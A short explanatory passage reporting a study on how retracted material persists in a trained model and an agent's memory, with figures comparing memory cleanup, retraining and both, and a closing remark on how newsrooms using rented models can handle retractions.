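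Copies of a retracted claim inside a trained model need a different repair. Zhao and colleagues tested a small model that had learned from material they later withdrew. Cleaning the agent's memory raised the model's score for suppressing that material only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Further training raised it to 85.7%, but without a memory cleanup, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information. Doing both reduced that share to zero. A newsroom that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it to forget one story, so it has to put the retraction in the model's context whenever the story comes up.
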